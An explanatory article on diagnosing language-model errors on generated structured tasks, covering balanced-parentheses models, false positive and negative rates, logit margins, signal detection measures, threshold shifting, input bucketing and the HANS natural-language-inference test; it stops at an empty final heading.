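# Explaining a language model's errors from its internal mechanisms: false positives and false negatives on structured tasks

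## Structured tasks, kinds of error and the parts of a transformer

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a score for each possible continuation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. People usually measure a model's performance on a task by its accuracy, the share of inputs it answers correctly. Accuracy measures how often the model is wrong, but not why. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, offers a way to look for the causes. Researchers find the parts of the network that contributed to a wrong answer, change them, and check whether the answer changes too.

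The search is easiest on structured tasks, where a program generates every input and an explicit rule determines the correct answer. One of the simplest is deciding whether a string of parentheses is balanced.

### The balanced-parentheses task

A string is balanced if every opening parenthesis has a closing partner somewhere after it and no parenthesis is left over. To check this by hand, read from left to right and keep a running count, the depth: add one for each opening parenthesis and subtract one for each closing parenthesis. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first j symbols, the depth at position j is o(j) − c(j). A string of length n is balanced exactly when two conditions hold:

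- the depth ends at zero, so o(n) = c(n);
- the depth never falls below zero, so o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n.

| String | Depth after each symbol | Ends at zero | Never below zero | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| `(()(` | 1, 2, 1, 2 | no | yes | no |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | yes | no | no |
| `()))` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | no | no | no |

Counting alone will not show that the third string is unbalanced. Of all possible strings of 40 parentheses, about 12.5 percent contain equal numbers of each kind, but only 0.6 percent are balanced. A generator that chose each parenthesis by coin flip would therefore rarely produce a balanced string of that length, so dataset builders have to construct them on purpose.

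For *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) generated a million training strings of up to 40 parentheses. Half met both the count and nesting conditions and half met neither, so a model could fit the training data perfectly either by counting or by checking the nesting. They trained 270 small transformers on data of this kind, then tested them on 1,000 strings that pass the count but fail the nesting. *Patterning* (2026) uses 30 of the same models.

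### Two ways to be wrong

If "balanced" is the yes answer, a false positive is an unbalanced string that the model labels balanced, and a false negative is a balanced string that the model labels unbalanced. The two names swap if the question is instead whether the string is unbalanced.

A confusion matrix is a table that counts each combination of correct answer and model answer. A crude rule that Li and colleagues came across makes a good example. Some of their one-layer models, when tested on the unfamiliar strings, answered "balanced" whenever the first symbol was an opening parenthesis. Every balanced string starts that way, and so did half of the unbalanced strings in the ordinary data. On 1,000 ordinary strings, half of them balanced, the rule gives this matrix:

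| Correct answer | Rule answers "balanced" | Rule answers "unbalanced" |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 500 | 0 (false negatives) |
| Unbalanced | 250 (false positives) | 250 |

The accuracy is 75 percent, and all 250 errors are in one cell. A very different rule could have the same accuracy. If a rule classifies every unbalanced string correctly but rejects balanced strings nested beyond a certain depth, and half of the balanced strings are nested that deeply, it produces 250 false negatives and no false positives.

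It is useful to calculate a separate rate for each kind of error. The false positive rate is the share of unbalanced strings that the model labels balanced, and the false negative rate is the share of balanced strings that it labels unbalanced. For the first-symbol rule, these rates are 50 percent and zero whatever the proportion of balanced strings in the test set. Its accuracy changes with that proportion and is 95 percent when 90 percent of the strings are balanced. The false positive rate still depends on which unbalanced strings are in the test. A model that only counts makes no errors on Li and colleagues' ordinary data but wrongly labels all 1,000 of the held-back strings balanced.

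Some structured tasks have more than two possible answers. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) gave models an unfinished line of code and checked whether the next token closed one, two, three or four parentheses. The confusion matrix for this task has four rows and four columns, and "false positive" only makes sense relative to one chosen answer.

### How a transformer gets from tokens to an answer

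A transformer first splits its input into tokens. In the balanced-parentheses task, each parenthesis is one token, with a marker before the first and another after the last. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (64 in Li and colleagues' models). This vector also carries information about the token's position.

From here on, every position in the string has its own running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) centres its analysis on the fact that, at any point, the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Two kinds of component add to the stream.

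An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, the head computes a weight for every position it can draw on, and the weights sum to one. It multiplies the vectors at those positions by a learned matrix and takes the weighted average of the results. It then multiplies the average by a second learned matrix and adds the product to the residual stream. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so none uses another's output.

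A feed-forward neuron works at a single position. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in that position's vector and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. It then multiplies a fixed vector by the result and adds the product to the stream.

These parts are enough for the parentheses task. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes how one head can compute depth. The head gives equal weight to all tokens so far, and the learned matrix turns an opening parenthesis into a positive value and a closing one into a negative value. If these values are plus and minus one, their average at position t is the depth divided by t. After `(()`, for example, the average is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or one third. Neurons can then detect whether the average is negative, and a head in the next layer can gather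 that information from every position at the end marker, where the model gives its answer.

In this scheme, checking the second condition takes two rounds of attention, one to compute the depth at every position and one to look for a dip. None of Li and colleagues' one-layer models learned to check nesting, but some with two or three layers did. This is consistent with the scheme but does not show that the deeper models use it.

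After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get the logits, one score for each possible answer. The highest logit wins. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, define the margin on an input as the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among the wrong ones:

margin = logit(correct answer) − max logit(wrong answers)

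The model is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. If the margin is exactly zero, a fixed tie-breaking rule determines the model's answer. For example, a model given `())(` might produce logits of 2.1 for "balanced" and 1.4 for "unbalanced". The correct answer is "unbalanced", so the margin is 1.4 − 2.1 = −0.7, and the model's answer of "balanced" is a false positive.

The margin is more informative than the verdict alone because it distinguishes a near miss from a confident mistake. It can also be split into contributions from the model's components. The final vector is a sum of component outputs, and the last step is a matrix multiplication, so each logit is also a sum of contributions. With two possible answers, so is the margin. In the invented example, the −0.7 might consist of +0.1 from the original token vector, +1.2 from a head that responds to dips below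 zero, −2.1 from a head that responds to the final depth, and +0.1 from the neurons. The second head pushes towards "balanced" because the final depth is zero, and its contribution outweighs the first head's.

Splitting the margin into direct contributions has two complications. The first is layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each component reads from it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this rescaling on any fixed input as approximately a common factor on all the contributions, so the margin can still be split among the components. The second, more serious complication is that a component in an early layer also affects later components, and its direct contribution leaves out that influence. A head with a direct contribution of zero may still have caused a later head to go wrong.

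### Describing an error and explaining it

Suppose a model often labels long unbalanced strings as balanced. The description "it fails on long strings" is then true and useful for predicting where more errors will occur, but it does not identify what went wrong inside the network on any of them.

An explanation could, for example, involve the averaging head described above. A string of 4 parentheses with two surplus opening ones ends at depth 2, and the head's output at the last parenthesis is 2/4, or 0.5. A string of 40 with the same surplus also ends at depth 2, but the output is only 2/40, or 0.05. If the neuron that pushes towards "unbalanced" becomes active only above 0.1, it is active on the short string and inactive on the long one. This explanation specifies a head, a neuron and a computation. It also implies a test. Raising the head's output on the long string to 0.5, with everything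 else unchanged, should switch the answer to "unbalanced".

Another explanation fits the same description. In Li and colleagues' data, string lengths are typically within about 3 of 20, so training would include almost no strings near length 40. The vectors that encode late positions might then be poorly fitted and happen to raise the logit for "balanced". Counting errors by length could not distinguish the two explanations. If this one is right, correcting the averaging head would not help, but replacing the position vectors would.

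A mechanistic explanation of an error claims that a named computation, in named components, produced this wrong answer on this input, and that changing that computation would change the answer. Barez and colleagues similarly hold that mechanistic work in general must engage with the model's internals and support causal claims by intervening on them. The usual interventions are ablation, which replaces a component's output with an uninformative value, and activation patching, which replaces it with the component's output from a run on another input.

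The distinction is older than neural networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a randomised trial, which can establish that a drug causes recovery without revealing how the drug works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, contrast causal explanations with merely statistical ones, in which a factor counts as explanatory if it changes the probability of the outcome. In the example above, length easily meets this statistical criterion, and it would do so even if length had no effect of its own and long strings merely tended to be deeper.

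Some philosophers want a mechanism to include as much relevant detail as possible, while others hold that leaving things out can improve an explanation. Michael Strevens, for example, keeps only the factors that made a difference to whether the event happened at all. Leaving out detail seems more practical when explaining errors. The event to explain is a negative margin, and a component that moved the margin from −0.70 to −0.71 is not part of the reason it was negative. But the explanation still has to be about the error, and Zhang and colleagues point out that an account of how a model succeeds at a task does not necessarily explain its failures. This is a problem for circuits, the small sub-networks that researchers propose as explanations.

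Describing errors is still important. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls a sharp split between behavioural and mechanistic approaches misleading at best, because behavioural studies find the phenomena that need explaining and catalogue their features. For example, nobody would have had a reason to inspect the averaging head without the observation about long strings.

### Why small models and generated inputs

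On a structured task, it is clear whether the model has made an error. The two depth conditions, for example, determine the correct label for every string. In ordinary language, an apparent mistake may come from an ambiguous question or a bad label, so someone looking for its cause inside the model could be trying to explain a fault in the dataset.

The supply of inputs is also practically unlimited. A researcher who wants to test strings that dip below zero exactly once, near the end, can generate a thousand of them in moments with a program. It is also practical to train many small models. Li and colleagues trained 15 copies of each configuration, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the data, which let them see how much of a model's behaviour was due to chance.

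Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers can observe a network's internals exactly, repeat an experiment perfectly and intervene at any point, advantages that few natural sciences have. This is also true of a large model if its weights are available, but the number of parts becomes unmanageable. Elhage and colleagues began with transformers that had at most two layers and no feed-forward neurons, when GPT-3, a large model of that period, had 96 layers. They called leaving out the neurons a major weakness of their work. Barez and colleagues still list poor scaling among the field's main limitations, along with interventions that work in one model but fail to transfer to another.

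The models Rai and colleagues tested fall between these extremes. They are pretrained language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, and the smaller ones do badly. Every version of GPT-2 tested scored zero when the line of code needed four closing parentheses. These results don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. Anthropic, where Elhage and colleagues did their work, has since published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its model Claude wrote largely autonomously over 11 days.

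## What the balance of false positives and false negatives suggests

When a program supplies both the inputs and the correct answers, the two error rates are easy to measure. Their balance makes some causes more likely and rules others out, though it doesn't identify a cause. For example, a model that never rejects a balanced string is probably not running a nesting check that sometimes gives the wrong answer.

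### Ability and leaning

A model can label an unbalanced string "balanced" for two reasons. Its internal evidence may be the same as for a balanced string, or the evidence may differ but fall short of an unusually high threshold for answering "unbalanced". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* describes accuracy as a mixture of how well an observer can tell two states of the world apart and how cautiously the observer responds. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study perception, measures the two separately.

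The theory treats every decision as a comparison between one number, the evidence, and a threshold. For a model that answers yes or no, a natural choice of evidence is the yes–no gap, which is the logit for yes minus the logit for no. The threshold is zero because the model outputs yes when the gap is above zero. The gap has the same size as the margin, but its sign depends on which answer the model gives, not on whether that answer is right.

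Let H be the hit rate, the share of yes-inputs that the model gets right (one minus the false negative rate), and let F be the false positive rate. The function z, the inverse of the normal distribution function, turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, collect the formulas and methods for computing such measures. The two needed here are the sensitivity d′ and the criterion c:

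d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence on yes-inputs and on no-inputs, in units of their spread. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. It is negative when the model leans towards yes and positive when it leans towards no.

Here are two invented models on a test set in which half the correct answers are yes:

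| Model | H | F | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 90% | 2.56 | 0 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.19 | 90% | 3.20 | −0.72 |

A and B are equally accurate, even though B separates the two classes better, because B's threshold for answering yes is too low. Moving that threshold to the midpoint would raise B's accuracy to about 94.5 percent. A's threshold is already at the midpoint, so A can improve only with better evidence.

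*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared one such pair, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, on a benchmark where models decide whether a request needs an external tool. Their balanced accuracies, which weight the two classes equally, were 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many that didn't need it.

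The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, as often happens on structured tasks, because z is then infinite. A common remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of yes answers in each class and 1 to the size of the class. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies it to refusals of safe and unsafe requests. The rule from the previous section that answers "balanced" whenever the first symbol is an opening parenthesis has H = 1 and F = 0.5. The corrected d′ for this same rule is 3.09 with 500 strings in each class and 2.33 with 50. When one kind of error never occurs, the raw counts are more informative than d′.

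### Checking the equal-variance assumption

Both formulas assume that the evidence is normally distributed in each class, with the same spread. A single pair of error rates isn't enough to test this. But if a researcher has recorded the gap on every input, they can move the threshold from very high to very low and plot the hit rate against the false positive rate at each setting. This curve is called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. Plotting z(H) against z(F) instead gives a straight line if the distributions are normal. The line's slope is the spread for no-inputs divided by the spread for yes-inputs, so it should be 1 if the spreads are equal.

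Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found slopes below 1 in all 42 combinations of three models, two sets of factual questions and seven sampling temperatures. The lowest was 0.52. That study used the average log-probability of the model's own answer as the evidence, and its two classes were right and wrong answers, so the exact slopes may not carry over to yes/no tasks. But a slope that far below 1 would make d′ depend on the threshold. If model A's line had a slope of 0.6, raising its threshold until F fell to 0.01 would lower H to about 0.74 and raise the d′ given by the formula from 2.56 to 2.98, with no change in the evidence.

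The conclusion that model B is better than A is safer, because at A's false positive rate of 0.10, B would have the higher hit rate unless the slope of B's line were above about 2.6. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not depend on the assumption. It is the probability that a randomly chosen yes-input has a larger gap than a randomly chosen no-input, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

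Cacioli found that changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, changes the AUC as well as the threshold. The AUC changed by 0.071 to 0.146 over the range tested, because temperature changes which answers the model produces.

### Missing, extra and noisy tests

Signal detection theory treats evidence as one graded quantity. Many structured tasks instead use a rule made of separate conditions, and whether the errors are false positives or false negatives follows from the rule's logic.

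When the correct rule has two conditions, a model that checks only one of them can make false positives but not false negatives. For example, a string of parentheses is balanced if its depth ends at zero and never falls below zero. A model that checks only the final depth accepts every balanced string, so it makes no false negatives. Its false positives are the strings that end at depth zero but fall below it along the way, such as `())(`. A model that checks both conditions and also requires something extra, such as nesting no deeper than five, makes only false negatives.

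When the rule is "P or Q", a missing test causes false negatives instead of false positives. For example, a string is unbalanced if its final depth is not zero or its depth falls below zero at any point. If "unbalanced" is the yes answer, a model that checks only the final depth never flags a balanced string, but it misses `())(`, which is a false negative.

| Fault | Correct rule "P and Q" | Correct rule "P or Q" |
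|---|---|---|
| Checks only P | False positives only | False negatives only |
| Also requires R | False negatives only | False negatives only |
| Also accepts R as enough | False positives only | False positives only |
| Tests P unreliably | Both kinds | Both kinds |

Noise produces both kinds of error, but usually in unequal amounts. Suppose the test for P gives the wrong result on a random 10 percent of inputs and the test for Q is perfect. Under "P and Q", the model wrongly rejects 10 percent of yes-inputs. It can wrongly accept only inputs that fail P and satisfy Q, because the test for Q rejects the others. If half of the no-inputs are like this, the false positive rate is 5 percent. Under "P or Q", the imbalance reverses. The model wrongly accepts 10 percent of no-inputs, but it still accepts every yes-input that satisfies Q.

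A test set can completely hide either false positives or false negatives. In the ordinary data that Li, Kaufmann and colleagues generated, every unbalanced string fails both the count and nesting conditions. A model with a noisy count and a perfect nesting check would make no false positives on this data, so it would look exactly like a model with an extra requirement. Because very different rules can produce the same confusion matrix, the table above only suggests hypotheses to test.

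Dong and colleagues' test set suggests that larger models may be missing a check. Each of its 1,880 questions describes an object or place in some state and asks whether using a certain tool would be wise. A program scores each question by how much closer to normal the tool would bring the object or place. For example, if a room is one step too wet and a dehumidifier removes two steps of moisture, the room ends up one step too dry, so the score is zero and the correct answer is no. Models said yes to such overshoots about as often as to actions that helped. They may be checking that the tool works in the right direction without checking whether it goes too far. However, all the questions with a score of zero were slight overshoots, so the fault could lie in where the scoring rule separates yes from no. The median model also said yes to only about half of the helpful actions, which a missing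 check cannot explain and which seems more consistent with a high threshold for answering yes.

### Default answers

One-sided errors also arise when a model has a default answer and departs from it only on sufficient evidence. A one-layer toy transformer trained on two-digit subtraction shows how a network can implement this. For each problem a − b, the model must output a plus or minus sign before the number. Zero counts as positive, so plus is correct for 50.5 percent of all possible pairs.

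The network contains neurons whose input rises linearly with b − a. When a is much larger than b, they output nothing. As b overtakes a, they lower the logit for plus and raise the logit for minus by about the same amount. No comparable set of neurons responds to evidence that the answer is positive. With all information about a and b removed, the logit for plus is 18.6 and the logit for minus is 6.2, so the network always answers plus and its accuracy is 50.5 percent. If minus is the yes answer, all of those errors are false negatives.

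Counting the intact network's errors by sign would show whether they are also false negatives, but the published analysis gives only the overall accuracy. They could be false negatives on pairs where b is only slightly larger than a and the evidence for minus is still too weak. The network gets about 1.5 percent of signs wrong, and pairs in which b exceeds a by one or two make up about 2 percent of the total, enough to account for the errors. However, the neuron that the analysis examines most closely has the input 0.024(b − a) + 0.126, which becomes positive while a is still about five larger than b. Evidence for minus therefore starts to build up before b exceeds a, which could offset the default or even produce false positives near a = b.

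An ablation in the same network shows that removing the evidence does not necessarily make a network fall back on a default answer. Zeroing the 270 neurons that respond to b − a reduced accuracy from 98.5 to 12.7 percent. Always answering plus would score 50.5 percent and always answering minus 49.5 percent, so the ablated network must have been doing something else, perhaps outputting a number where a sign belonged.

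Pretrained models make a similar mistake. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) reports that when models compute a − b and b is larger than a, they often get the magnitude right but leave out the minus sign. A simple classifier trained on their hidden states could still tell positive results from negative ones, so the information was in the network but did not reach the answer. This is what one would expect if "no sign" were the default.

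### Yes-bias and position bias in recent models

Language models often lean towards one answer, but the direction varies. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 generated yes/no questions, such as whether something that must be true is also probable, with step-by-step reasoning turned off where possible. It measured bias as accuracy on questions where yes is correct minus accuracy on questions where no is correct. Qwen3-0.6B scored +0.84, leaning towards yes, and Granite 3.2 8B scored −0.60, leaning towards no, although their overall accuracies were similar, at 55 and 61 percent. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50 percent, the level expected from random guessing, on both kinds of question.

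A single bias score can mislead, however. Gemma 4 31B scored −0.20, which suggests a moderate lean towards no, but the difference came entirely from negated questions. On questions without negation, it was correct 97.7 percent of the time when the answer was yes and 98.0 percent when it was no. Some negated questions, such as "Does it not follow that…?", can sound like a request for agreement, so the model may have misread them.

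Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models and found a bias towards answering "no" in English. Rephrasing a neutral choice between two options as a yes/no question increased the answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 percent. Asking whether the model disagreed, which reverses what "no" means, still increased the answers equivalent to "no" in four of the five models. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) found a bias towards "yes". Three models were more than 77 percent accurate when the correct answer was "yes" and less than 65 percent accurate when it was "no".

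Such a bias may be toward the word "no", toward the position where an option appears, or toward rejecting something. To isolate the bias toward the word, Dong and colleagues added reversed questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" means that the tool should be used. In four of 16 models, this bias accounted for most of the bias against acting. In the other 12, a bias against acting remained after the researchers subtracted the effect of the word.

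*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten frontier models over 1.35 million trials. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so the study measures leanings rather than errors. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible lean, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −0.91, of which −0.70 was towards the word "no" and −0.21 towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna, with its reasoning off, looked almost neutral at −0.08, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, it leaned +0.42 towards whichever answer affirmed the proposition. Asking each question in two opposite forms and comparing the answers would have missed this lean.

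In multiple-choice tests, the corresponding fault is a preference for one answer position. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran the same test once for each position, putting the correct option there on every question. With five worked examples in the prompt, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B varied by 56.9 points between the best and worst positions, and that of GPT-5.2 by 2.2. Models that reason at length before answering showed almost no such preference. Size alone did not guarantee this, since GPT-5.2 without its reasoning mode still varied by 20.8 points in Chinese.

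### How base rates distort accuracy

How much a lean costs depends on the base rate, the share p of inputs for which yes is correct:

accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)

Model A scores 90 percent at any value of p, the share of questions whose correct answer is yes. Model B, which leans towards yes, scores 97.2 percent when p is 0.9 and 82.8 percent when p is 0.1. Which model scores higher therefore depends on the test set. Hasan and colleagues tested more valid inferences than invalid ones, and giving their four kinds of question equal weight lowered the strong models' accuracy by up to about nine points.

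A bias towards one answer can improve accuracy. In Braun's experiments, Mistral-Small-24B made many false positives on one contract task, and a wording that pushed it towards "no" improved its accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B made only nine false positives on another contract task, and pushing it towards "no" reduced its accuracy.

B's lean might not be a fault in the setting where it arose, either. If the variances are equal, the criterion that maximises accuracy is ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′. B's criterion of −0.72 is optimal when about 91 percent of inputs are yes-inputs. A model trained on data with that base rate and tested on an even split would seem biased because the base rate had changed.

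Stating the base rate in the prompt moves the criterion too. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked models whether a person or an AI had written various German texts and told them what share came from AI. When the stated share goes from 20 to 80 percent, an ideal observer's gap should rise by ln 16, or 2.77, on every text. In six pretrained models, the gap rose by only 6 to 51 percent of that amount. After the further training that turns such models into assistants, it rose too far in five of the six, by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, with no consistent direction. The criterion therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and one measured with a particular wording may not hold with another.

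### Shifting the threshold

To test whether a lean alone explains a model's errors, researchers can record the yes–no gap on every input, use some of the inputs to choose one constant, subtract it from the gaps on the others, and count the errors on those again. Errors that disappear were due to the lean. Subtracting a constant cannot change the order of the inputs, so any failure to rank yes-inputs above no-inputs will remain.

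In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) ran this test on logic problems. Qwen3-0.6B had to judge whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest contained one edit that made them invalid. The model said yes every time, so it made 600 false positives and no false negatives. The gap still separated valid from invalid conclusions fairly well, with an AUC of 0.887, but its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Subtracting a constant from the gap, chosen on 29 of the 30 proof structures and tested on the remaining one, in rotation, raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. Subtracting the median gap worked equally well. Because the median divides the answers evenly, about 114 false positives and 114 false negatives must have remained. The model's lean toward yes explains why all the original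 errors were false positives, but it doesn't explain the errors that remained after the correction.

The same correction barely helped the larger Qwen3-4B. That model was already over 92 percent accurate and its gaps were roughly centred on zero, so a bias toward one answer could not be the main cause of its errors.

Moving the threshold doesn't correct errors caused by a missing test, even though a missing test can produce the same one-sided errors as a misplaced threshold. If a parentheses model's gap depends only on the final depth, then the unbalanced string `())(` and the balanced string `(())` have the same gap, and no threshold separates them. The first-symbol rule has only two possible gaps, so moving its threshold either leaves accuracy at 75 percent or makes every answer the same, which lowers accuracy to 50 percent.

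A shift also cannot correct evidence that favours the wrong answer. When Villuri and colleagues had Qwen3-4B answer with arbitrary letters, "B" for valid and "A" for invalid, one ordering of the options gave an AUC of 0.03, which means the model ranked the inputs almost perfectly in reverse. Accuracy after the correction was about 50 percent. Laubrock found weaker reversals on the German texts. The assistant version of Qwen3-8B had a d′ of −1.01 on newspaper articles, calculated from the ordering of its gaps. A lean towards one answer affects all texts alike, so it cannot cause this reversal. Features typical of human writing must have been pushing the answer towards "AI".

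Sometimes a model's bias toward one answer hides almost no ability. Villuri and colleagues also tested Qwen3-0.6B on working out where an ant ends up after four to six moves on a grid. The model again answered yes every time, but here the AUC was only 0.54, and a classifier trained on its hidden states reached just 0.58. The confusion matrix still had the same shape as in the logic task.

With more than two possible answers, one constant is not enough, and the correction has to adjust each option's logit. For speech models, *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports gains of about 3 to 21 percentage points from fitting a new decision rule to the same logits. The share of the problem this solved varied widely. In Phi-4-MM on one dataset, the new rule gained 7.5 points, while a classifier reading the model's internal state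 gained another 36.8.

Correcting the logits shows how much of the error comes from a bias toward one answer, but not where in the network that bias arises. Dong and colleagues shifted the criterion by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations. They then trained four models to imitate their own altered versions. The criterion shifted with no significant change in sensitivity, and a random vector of the same length did not have this effect. Accuracy rose in models that had been too reluctant to act and fell in those that had been too ready to act.

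## Sorting errors into buckets

A confusion matrix puts all false positives in one cell, even when they have nothing else in common. To tell them apart, a researcher can divide the inputs into buckets, groups that share a stated property, and calculate an error rate for each. The most useful properties are those on which plausible wrong rules disagree, so the procedure starts with the rules:

1. List candidate rules that the model might be following, including the correct one.
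2. Find properties of the inputs on which these rules give different answers.
3. Generate enough inputs for every possible combination of the properties.
4. Calculate the model's error rate in each bucket, with a confidence interval.
5. Compare these rates with the rates each rule predicts.
6. Generate fresh inputs and check that the result holds.

### A worked example with 64 strings

There are 64 strings of six parentheses, few enough to test them all. Five are balanced: `((()))`, `(()())`, `(())()`, `()(())` and `()()()`. Here are four wrong rules for answering "balanced", with the confusion matrix each would produce:

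| Answers "balanced" if the string | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has equal numbers of each parenthesis | 5 | 0 | 15 | 44 |
| never falls below depth zero | 5 | 0 | 15 | 44 |
| starts with an opening parenthesis | 5 | 0 | 27 | 32 |
| is balanced and never goes deeper than 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 59 |

The equal-numbers rule and the never-below-zero rule have identical matrices, but they have no false positives in common. They can't, because a string that passes both tests is balanced. `())(()` fools the equal-numbers rule, for example, and `((()()` fools the never-below-zero rule. Sorting the strings by which condition they fail separates the two rules at once. The last four columns show how many errors each rule makes in each bucket:

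| Bucket | Strings | Equal numbers | Never below zero | Opening first | Depth at most 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, depth 1 or 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced, depth 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ends at zero but falls below it | 15 | 15 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Never falls below zero but ends above it | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Falls below zero and doesn't end there | 29 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Li and colleagues used 1,000 unfamiliar strings to distinguish counting from a nesting check. All of them belong in the bucket of strings whose count ends at zero but drops below zero along the way.

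These buckets separate some pairs of rules better than others. The never-below-zero and opening-first rules both fail on all 15 strings that never fall below zero but end above it. The two rules differ on the 12 strings that start with an opening parenthesis and later fall below zero, so the first symbol should be a third property to sort by. Three yes/no properties would normally give eight buckets, but here they give six because every string that starts with a closing parenthesis falls below zero immediately.

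A deterministic rule can produce an intermediate error rate. The opening-first rule fails on 5 of the 15 strings that fall below zero but end at zero, a rate of 33 percent, and those five are exactly the ones that start with an opening symbol. When a real model has a 33 percent error rate in some bucket, researchers should look for a property that separates its errors from its correct answers in the same way before concluding that the model is unreliable there.

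Strings of length 6 provide very little evidence about the depth rule, since only one balanced string, `((()))`, goes deeper than 2. Of the 42 balanced strings of length 10, 26 do. The test should also include deep strings that are unbalanced. Suppose a model counts depth, but its count never rises above 2. It rejects `((()))`, because the count falls below zero at the last symbol, but it accepts `(((())`, which has two surplus opening parentheses. A test with only balanced strings would miss the second error.

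### How many inputs a bucket needs

If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, testing all 64 strings leaves no sampling error. There are too many longer strings to test them all, so the error rate in a bucket is an estimate from a sample. If 30 of 100 strings are wrong, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 21 to 40 percent. With 300 wrong out of 1,000, it narrows to about 27 to 33 percent.

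The error rate needs a confidence interval even when a bucket has no errors. After n inputs without an error, the upper 95 percent limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 14 percent for 20 inputs and 1 percent for 300. Twenty correct answers therefore exclude a rule that always fails in that bucket, but not one that fails a tenth of the time.

If no candidate rule predicts the observed rates, the list of candidates was incomplete. If one does, an unlisted rule might predict the same rates. Even the right rule describes the model's answers without showing which components produce them.

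### The HANS test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, applied the same design to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. When it does, the correct label is "entailment". They suspected that models trained on MNLI, a large crowdsourced dataset, were following three crude rules:

| Heuristic | Answers "entailment" if the hypothesis | A pair on which it fails |
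|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. |

Training did little to discourage these rules because few examples contradicted them. In MNLI, 2,158 examples supported the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 contradicted it. In 133 of the contradicting examples, the premise had a negation and the hypothesis did not, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation.

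For each heuristic, the test set, HANS, has five templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. A program filled each template 1,000 times, producing 30,000 pairs. Because every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence has full lexical overlap, McCoy and colleagues kept the narrower cases out of the broader buckets. They used only verbs that appeared in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in the MNLI training data, so that unfamiliar grammar would not explain the errors.

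All four models tested had nearly perfect accuracy when the correct answer was "entailment" and mostly below 10 percent when it was not. If "entailment" counts as the positive answer, almost all their errors were false positives. Crowdworkers also made errors, but their accuracy was almost the same on both kinds of sentence pair, at 75 and 77 percent.

Smaller buckets showed that BERT, the strongest of the four models, was not simply following the lexical overlap rule. It got 39 percent right on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but none on pairs that swapped subject and object. Adding 30,000 similar examples to the training data mostly fixed the errors on HANS. However, when all the added passive examples were labeled "non-entailment", BERT got every passive pair labeled "entailment" wrong, probably because it had learned a new shortcut.

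### What followed HANS

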